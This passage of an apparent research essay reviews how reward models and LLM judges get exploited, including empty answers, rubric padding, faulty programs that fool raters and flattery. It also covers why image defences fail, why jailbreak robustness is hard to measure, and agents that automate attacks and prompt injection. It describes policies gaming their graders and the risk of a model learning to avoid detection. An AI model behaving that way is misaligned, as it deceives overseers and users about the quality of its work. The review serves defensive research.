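The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one, so size alone did not make a judge robust. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had success with a simple form of retraining, in which they cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentence, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders.

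*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), a project begun at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested that defence by automatically searching for new empty answers. On 2 to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset, at least one of the new strings fooled the retrained judge. None of the strings fooled it when added to a full but wrong solution. As with KataGo, preparing for known attacks left the judge vulnerable to some new ones, but here the remaining weakness was small.

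Li and colleagues also used the strings they found to make judges more robust. With an ordinary judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems and three of ten on another. With a judge retrained on the strings, it collapsed in none. Variety among the training examples was important for some judges. One judge had a 32% failure rate on unfamiliar attacks after retraining on a random sample of the strings, and 10% after retraining on a sample balanced across nine kinds of trick.

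For essays and advice there is no correct solution to compare with, so developers give the judge a rubric, or list of criteria. A policy can then exploit gaps in the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its starting version on the rubric but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. The judges had applied the rubric well, but the rubric rewarded completeness and did too little to penalise padding, factual errors and irrelevance, so a more robust judge would not fix the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training starts, and mentions another method that drops some criteria at random at each step so that the policy does not train against a fixed rubric.

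Developers can overestimate an LLM judge's reliability even when they check it against human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers tuned until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small sample. On the full set of 54 code repositories, agreement was 51.9%. An automatic optimiser had also exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by putting them in a stock opening for every explanation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences and found that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the layout of its instructions and the model it uses. A developer who tests one configuration therefore learns little about others.

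### Whether fresh human feedback is enough

In 2023, a reader commenting on FAR AI's document about vulnerable machine-learning systems questioned whether training on human feedback needs a robust reward model. The reader argued that if the policy finds a flaw in the reward model, people will give its bad answers low ratings in the next round, and those ratings will correct the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate about the current policy's answers, so poor robustness just means that developers have to collect more feedback. The reader thought the extra feedback was affordable and that less would be needed as models improved.

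Adam Gleave of FAR AI partly agreed but thought the extra human feedback needed could be enormous. If the reward model generalises well from each correction, the feedback it needs might grow in proportion to the task. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, it could grow exponentially, and the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people rate the policy directly. Gleave also pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable. He saw no reason why accidental adversarial training, in which the policy happens to find flaws, would work better.

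Gao and colleagues had done a calculation that favours the reader. Suppose the developer collects fresh feedback and retrains the reward model $k$ times, each time after an equal share of the distance $d$. With reinforcement learning, true reward becomes

$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

This equals $k$ times the gain from a single round of length $d/k$, so twice as many rounds can bring twice the gain if $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. If each new batch of flaws is harder to find or correct than the last, doubling the gain takes more than twice the work.

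The fourth-power rule of Aouad and colleagues applies to feedback collected in advance, which is not the case the reader had in mind, so it supports Gleave less than it appears to. Together, the two calculations suggest that a developer who keeps collecting feedback may avoid the exponential scaling, while one who relies on a fixed dataset will not. Gleave expected developers to collect as little fresh feedback as they could, because it is a nuisance to organise. The spread of AI judges makes that worry more serious. In the run that collapsed on empty answers, no person was rating the policy's output, so the judge went uncorrected until the researchers looked.

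The reader also mentioned direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this would only make the problem less visible. That suspicion has held up. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and others in which true quality rose and fell in the same way under such methods.

Gleave and the reader disagreed most about how dangerous an exploited reward model is. The reader expected the exploitation to make a system less useful, early and obviously enough for companies to deal with it. Gleave feared that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could build up a part of the system that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or train it to avoid detection. He thought the risk would grow when systems are trained in abilities that people lack, because this takes many more training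 steps than human raters can keep up with. Neither offered experimental evidence. Gleave was in any case pessimistic about making models robust and preferred fault-tolerant alignment.

### What companies already have reason to fix

A chatbot that writes "Solution" and stops is worthless to customers. Its developer will also notice quickly, since in the collapsed run the answers got much shorter while the drift rose sharply. Flaws like these waste expensive training runs, so companies have reason to fund repairs, and they do. Staff or interns at NVIDIA and Tencent did much of the work on hardened reward models and judges, and a security company started more of it.

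Academics are active as well. In a short review of earlier work, *RubricArmor* cites four papers from 2026 on gaming rubrics or preventing it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) calls the security risks of AI judges "largely unexplored" after screening 863 works and selecting 45. But its search would miss many papers on reward hacking, because it combined the term "LLM-as-a-Judge" with words such as "security" and "privacy" and mostly kept papers from leading journals and conferences. Its finding that the work is scattered across separate communities is more convincing, and Tamber and colleagues make the same complaint about research on text-scoring models.

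Much of the work a newcomer might do to harden reward models against gibberish, padding or empty answers would therefore probably be done by others anyway. Safety-motivated work may have mattered more at the start. Gao and colleagues presented their study as a way to avoid dangerous misalignment in future systems, and their gold model let others measure overoptimisation without paying human raters. The teams at NVIDIA and MIT both adopted it. The bird-or-bicycle contest, which needed a panel of people to judge each attack, did not attract a similar following.

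### Mistakes that human raters cannot see

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold-model method can't show what happens when human raters are wrong, because it treats the gold model's score as the truth. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a useful way to describe the problem. It writes a judge's score as

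$$\text{score}=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias in favour of certain kinds of answer and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking is the growth of $B$ during training. For a reward model trained on human ratings, one can split $B$ into the model's errors in predicting the raters and the raters' own errors. Fresh feedback reduces the errors of prediction. It leaves the raters' errors in place, because a reward model that predicted them perfectly would make the same mistakes.

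Suppose raters give 8 points to a program that looks finished but has a hidden fault, and 5 to an honest reply that the task is only half done. If raters keep judging this way, more ratings will still put the faulty program at 8, and training will produce more programs like it. The reader's argument against Gleave fails here, as the reader accepted that people themselves must be robust to the AI system.

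Current defences don't cover this case well either. The attack by Bukharin and colleagues finds answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses flaws that all the reward models share, as they acknowledge. Two models trained on the ratings of similar people will tend to share those people's errors. The tests on mathematics avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers. An earlier method by Kirchner and colleagues for training a verifier against attacks also relies on known answers, and Bukharin and colleagues describe it as limited to problems that a program can check.

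Companies still have a reason to fix some of these mistakes. A customer who runs a faulty program will eventually find the fault and may switch to a competitor. The incentive is much weaker when customers can't spot the mistake either, for instance when a model writes a long analysis that nobody has time to repeat. Companies may even have an incentive to keep a model's flattery, since it can please both raters and customers. They are therefore most likely to neglect mistakes that neither raters nor customers notice before the harm is done.

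That argument is about incentives, and it is harder to establish how many people work on the problem. The field is not empty, even though papers on reward models rarely deal with the problem. Much of the relevant research is called scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of them. A count of papers on reward hacking would miss most of this research. Safety funders also pay for related work, such as the tests of human oversight in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals.

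Scalable oversight also raises the robustness problem in another form. If an AI assistant helps a rater find faults, training rewards the policy for answers that fool the assistant as well. Someone with experience attacking models could test for this by taking questions with known answers, hiding the answers from the raters and their assistants, and training a policy on the resulting scores. If approval rises faster than accuracy, the policy is exploiting the raters, and the gap between the two measures how badly.

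## Whether more researchers bring more progress

The $k/N$ rule assumes that extra effort on robustness still produces progress, though less each time. Researchers have been attacking and defending models on the same small image test since about 2017, so the field's record can be used to check this assumption.

### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has shifted each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds an attack that works better. The table gives the best defence published up to each year, with scores as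 of April 2026.

| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Same model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The first row shows the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. No entry from 2022 beat the 2021 record, and the 2024 leader was still on top because the list had no later entries. A network with no defence gets 94.8% of unaltered photographs right and none of the attacked ones. The leading defence is about one point less accurate than that on unaltered photographs, but an attacker can still lower its accuracy by 20 points with changes that people would barely notice.

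Robustness has improved, but more slowly as the field has grown. Carlini's list had just over 1,000 papers in late 2019, and the field had about 10,000 by 2024. Very roughly, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 60% over the first thousand papers and by another 14 points over the next nine thousand. At that rate, about 4 points per doubling, closing the remaining 20 points would take about 25 times as many papers as the field had in 2024. Most of those papers had nothing to do with CIFAR-10, so the projection shouldn't be taken literally. But the record fits diminishing returns well, and nothing in it suggests that a solution is close.

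Nicholas Carlini is more pessimistic. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear and would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke if the trend had continued. Instead, he said, the field had "plateaued". That is a little too strong, since the record rose by almost eight points between 2020 and 2024.

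A score of 73.7% also provides less security than it sounds. Carlini points out in an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, that an attacker facing a model with 70% robust accuracy can try four times and will probably succeed once. At 73.7%, four independent tries give the attacker about a 70% chance of at least one success. In slides for a conference talk, Carlini (2019) compares machine-learning defences, where the goal is to hold the attacker's chance of success to about one half, with cryptography, where designers aim for $2^{-128}$ and consider a cipher broken if that chance doubles.

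### Why published defences fail

Most papers that proposed a defence didn't raise the true score, because the defence didn't work. The usual attack follows the gradient of the model's loss. Suppose a defence rounds off every colour value before the image reaches the model. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The model is as easy to fool as before, but the attack can no longer use the gradient to find changes that fool it. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, gets around this by treating the rounding as smooth when it calculates the gradient.

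In the talk to alignment researchers, Carlini broke a defence from IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, by changing a single character of code. The model labelled 92% of photographs correctly. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on a sample of them, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. So he reversed the sign, which moved the attack in the direction that should have helped the model, and accuracy fell to 5%.

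The field has known about this kind of failure for years. Carlini and two co-authors showed that most of the defences they examined from the 2018 ICLR conference only made the attacker's search harder. According to the slides, four of the conference's 13 defence papers were out of scope, seven were broken and two held up. Carlini and others then wrote long guides to testing a defence properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences it tested, which came from the main machine-learning conferences.

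Ten of the thirteen teams had at least tried an adaptive attack, which was an improvement. But Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reports that the defences failed in the same way as earlier ones, even though their papers argued at length that they didn't have this flaw. He gives three reasons. Testing a defence well is difficult and takes a way of thinking that people trained in machine learning often lack. Each big conference received 50 to 100 defence papers and had too few reviewers who could check them. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try hard to break it, because breaking it would leave them with nothing to publish.

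Later failures suggest that careless review explains a good deal. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence whose developers claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could shift each pixel by half of the full range from black to white. No model can achieve this, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, leaving the model to guess among ten digits with 10% accuracy. Carlini changed one line of code and cut the model's accuracy to zero. The developers repaired the defence twice, and Carlini broke each repair with another one-line change.

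An automated benchmark doesn't fully prevent this either. Adding a method called MeanSparse to the 2024 leader on RobustBench raised its score against AutoAttack to 75.3%, which would have been a new record. An adaptive attack lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened when the method's inventors added it to the 2023 leader.

Carlini's published estimates of how many defences fail are in words rather than percentages. The abstract of his 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, says that several hundred papers had proposed defences and that "most proposed defenses are quickly broken". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes the same judgement of "most papers that propose defenses". The counts from 2018 and 2020 support these statements, as do the more than 30 published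 defences that Carlini had personally broken by 2024. He and his co-authors picked the thirteen defences from 2020 because they looked interesting, so breaking all thirteen doesn't show that every defence fails. "Most" is well supported for defences of this kind, but this doesn't mean that most papers in the field are useless, since many of them introduce attacks or measurements, which can be right even if every defence is wrong.

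### Why language models make it harder

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2026) argues that the people who now study jailbreaks start from this record and work on language-model problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. It warns that another decade of work may produce little. The paper is a new version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which made the same argument about difficulty, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.

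Progress against jailbreaks is hard to measure. A program can score an attack on an image, but harmful text has no formal definition. Early papers searched the model's reply for certain phrases, and later ones asked another language model to judge it. Many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A judge can also overrate a defence. A filter that works much like the judge will block the replies the judge would have marked as harmful and get a nearly perfect score, while harmful replies that both miss go uncounted.

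There is no natural limit on the prompts an attacker may use, because a model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt looks like. Researchers therefore have no agreed, restricted version of the problem on which to compare defences. Rando and colleagues add that some attacks shouldn't count, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied, but there is no standard for deciding which.

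The search for attacks is worse too. "Harmful" can't be written as a formula, so automated attacks are usually designed only to make the reply begin by agreeing. Even that search is close to random, because gradients are only a rough guide to text. In image research the strongest attacks came from optimisation, but against language models they often come from human experts, whom a defender can't call on a million times during training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how people therefore test their defences on fixed lists of old prompts, or with generic automated attacks that use little computing power, while experts go on breaking the same systems by hand.

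Rando and colleagues answer four objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They don't really dispute this, but they ask researchers to say whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or about scientific understanding, and to use well-defined problems when the aim is understanding. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that forbidden knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

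After the talk to alignment researchers, Adam Gleave raised a related objection with Carlini, that a text prompt might be easier to defend than an image because it has far fewer dimensions. Carlini agreed that it might, but said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

The other two objections are practical. First, companies now surround their models with filters and monitors, which may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but say that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Second, newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues attribute this to better average behaviour and say the worst case has "barely improved". By that standard, a model that takes experts seven hours to jailbreak is hardly better than one that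 takes ten minutes, since both can eventually be jailbroken. That seems too strict for misuse, where a novice may give up long before seven hours. It is more reasonable for a reward model, because training may keep searching for as long as the developer pays for it. The title's claim that there has been no progress at all goes further than the paper's own argument.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, independently reaches a similar diagnosis but puts more of the blame on researchers' choices. With images, a tester could check an attack by removing the limit on the attacker. If the defence didn't then fail completely, the attack was broken. This check no longer works for language models, because automated attacks often fail even with no limits and no defence to overcome. A low success rate is therefore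 very weak evidence that a defence works.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to measure one type of harm at a time, because some benchmarks combine dangerous instructions with copyright violations that certain developers never tried to prevent. They also want open models and shared leaderboards instead of contests to break the latest commercial system. But small perturbations were also a simple, measurable problem, and Gilmer complained that dozens of teams had optimised the measure and ignored real attackers. The same could happen with a narrower benchmark for language models unless people keep checking whether success on it carries over to real attacks.

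### Two readings of the record

Thousands of people have worked on robustness, and the easiest version of the problem remains unsolved. One could conclude that $k$ is low, so one more person adds little whatever their motive. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* leans towards this view. In 2023 FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve the problem before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved some time afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved, even though its definition of "solved" required only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

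The opposite conclusion starts from the same failures. If conferences reward apparent success, much of the crowd isn't contributing, and the field is smaller than it looks. Let $s$ be the share of its $N$ members whose work holds up. The effective size is then $sN$, and someone whose work reliably holds up adds

$$\frac{k}{sN}=\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{k}{N}.$$

If $s$ is one tenth, that person adds ten times the amount estimated from headcount. An average newcomer, whose work has a one-in-ten chance of holding up, still adds $k/N$. So the rule can be accurate for newcomers on average but far off for a particular one.

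Carlini's career shows how uneven contributions can be. He said in the *Cognitive Revolution* interview that, as of about a year earlier, his papers had probably broken more image-classifier defences than everyone else's combined. Breaking defences also takes little time. Four people spent two months on the thirteen defences of 2020, at most about two and a half person-weeks each, and the S&P defence took Carlini an hour or two. In 2024 he thought hundreds, if not thousands, of people were capable of such attacks, and he was so surprised at how few bothered that he offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to the next one.

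This looks like neglect for a bad reason, in 80,000 Hours' sense, and an opening for someone who doesn't need the usual publications. A new researcher may displace some work by others, since Carlini also said that others do less of this work partly because he gets to it first. Carlini didn't need a safety motive, and said in the interview that he does this work mostly because he enjoys it. He introduced himself to the alignment researchers as "a computer security person" and probably one of the least knowledgeable people in the room about alignment.

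If bad testing were the main obstacle to progress, progress should be quick where testing is sound. On RobustBench, a defence that merely confuses a weak attack hasn't been able to stay near the top since 2020, yet the record rose by only eight points in four years. This supports the view that the problem is hard. The impossible claims at S&P, however, support the view that bad testing is the main obstacle, since difficulty doesn't explain why reviewers accepted a result that simple arithmetic rules out.

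A funder could test this more directly by paying independent attackers to try to break the defences in a random half of the projects it supports, while those projects are under way. If that half produced more defences that survived later attacks, poor testing was holding the field back. If the teams only learned sooner that their ideas had failed, the obstacle is the difficulty of the problem itself.

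The record of image research suggests that many papers contributed nothing because they tested their defences poorly, and that the sound ones raised robustness scores slowly because the problem is hard. A careful evaluator can therefore add far more knowledge than $k/N$ implies without making any model much more robust. The value of that knowledge depends on who was going to rely on the defence. Hardly anyone depends on a CIFAR-10 classifier, so breaking another defence for it mainly saves other researchers' time. Showing that a safeguard fails matters much more if a company is about to release a model that relies on it.

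### Whether larger models are more robust

If making models larger were enough to make them robust, the field would need no extra people. In 2023, FAR AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and ordinary capability improve. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly and should eventually close if it improves faster.

On CIFAR-10 the gap has been closing. It was 43 points in 2018 and 20 in 2024. Part of the reason is that accuracy on unaltered images was already near its ceiling and had little room to rise. Network size has clearly helped. A 2021 method on RobustBench, which trained on 100 million artificial images, appears with three networks:

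| Network | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Small (18 layers) | 58.5% | 87.4% |
| Medium (28 layers) | 63.4% | 87.5% |
| Large (70 layers) | 66.1% | 88.7% |

Going from the smallest network to the largest added 7.6 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points on unaltered images. The returns diminish here as well, since the large network has about seven times as many parameters as the medium one but gained less than three points.

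The leaderboard also allows comparison at a fixed network size. The best result for the medium network rose from 59.5% in 2019 to 67.7% in 2024, a gain of about 8 points, while the overall record rose by 14. Better methods and more data therefore account for more than half of the improvement, and the rest came with bigger networks, usually trained on still more data. Data probably did more than methods. The 2024 method that reached 67.7% used 20 million artificial images, and without them it reached only 57.1%, on a slightly deeper network. So the people who built image generators contributed a good deal to robustness without working on it, and a count of robustness researchers leaves them out.

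All of these networks had adversarial training or a similar defence. Schwinn and colleagues note that attacks on images could generally break undefended models completely, whatever their size. Larger models make a defence work better, but somebody still has to supply it.

Hendrycks and Woodside doubted in 2022 that scaling could solve adversarial robustness at an affordable price. They wrote that robustness had no "economically feasible scaling laws", even against very simple attackers, and that no model had reached human-level robustness on handwritten digits. Later CIFAR-10 scores are consistent with this. The top-scoring model has 94 layers and was trained with 300 million artificial images, but still fails on about a quarter of attacked photographs.

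The evidence on language models is thinner. General capability explained little of how well companies' models resisted jailbreaks in Davies's comparison, and the larger Qwen judge was easier to fool than the smaller one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models also differed in training. Still, they suggest that developers can't rely on scale alone to make language models robust.

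### Agents that attack defences

The main message of Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 was that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence required its own attack, which a person had to design. AI agents have since begun to automate this work.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving them the paper and code for an image defence and asking for images that fool it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Real research code is messier, and the newer model handled it better. Those models are now well out of date, so 37% is a lower bound for current agents. Researchers in this area publish papers on this same task, as *AutoAdvExBench*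 points out, so an agent that did it better than people would be producing new research.

By March 2026 agents were also inventing attack methods. In the *Claudini* (2026) pipeline, a coding agent repeatedly proposes an improvement on existing attacks, writes the program and tests it, with no person involved. Each new method is available for the next round. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing automated methods at jailbreaks and prompt injection. They need full access to the model's internals, and they were compared with other programs, not with human experts. Even so, agents can now do the incremental work that Rando had asked people to stop publishing.

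*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least have to survive this kind of automated research. That would weaken the incentive problem Carlini described, since a reviewer could run the attack even if the defenders preferred not to. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a version for prompt injection that needs only a few tries, with a language model improving the injected text each time. Some of the ten defences it tested gave protection, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do instead of relying on the model to spot the attack.

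A test that takes little effort can also be weak. *APEX* (2026), which introduces another defence for agents, tried AutoDojo with one model and found that it hardly improved on the original attacks. The paper therefore left that setting out of its reported stress tests, but it openly said so and warned that the finding applied only to that combination. A failed attack may mean that the system is strong or that the attack is poor, and someone still has to find out which.

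How this changes the value of a human researcher depends on whether agents make people more productive or work without them. If agents make everyone four times as productive, the field does four times as much work, and under the logarithmic rule each unit of work is worth a quarter as much. One more person contributes four of these units, so their value is still $k/N$. If agents instead do ten times as much work as everyone in the field, without needing them, a person who does the same kind of work adds only $k/(11N)$. Finding new variants of known attacks seems to be heading towards the second case, because a program can check whether an attack on an image succeeded, or whether an agent sent the forbidden email, so agents can try and check attacks without a person.

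Defence is harder to automate than attack because a program can confirm that an attack worked but can't confirm that no attack exists. If the automated attacker used to test defences is weak, an agent that designs them will exploit it, as a policy exploits a weak reward model, and much faster than academics did by accident. As these agents produce more candidate defences, people who can recognise a false success will become more useful. So will people who can decide what an attacker should be allowed to do, or whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, because agents need both decisions before they have an objective to optimise.
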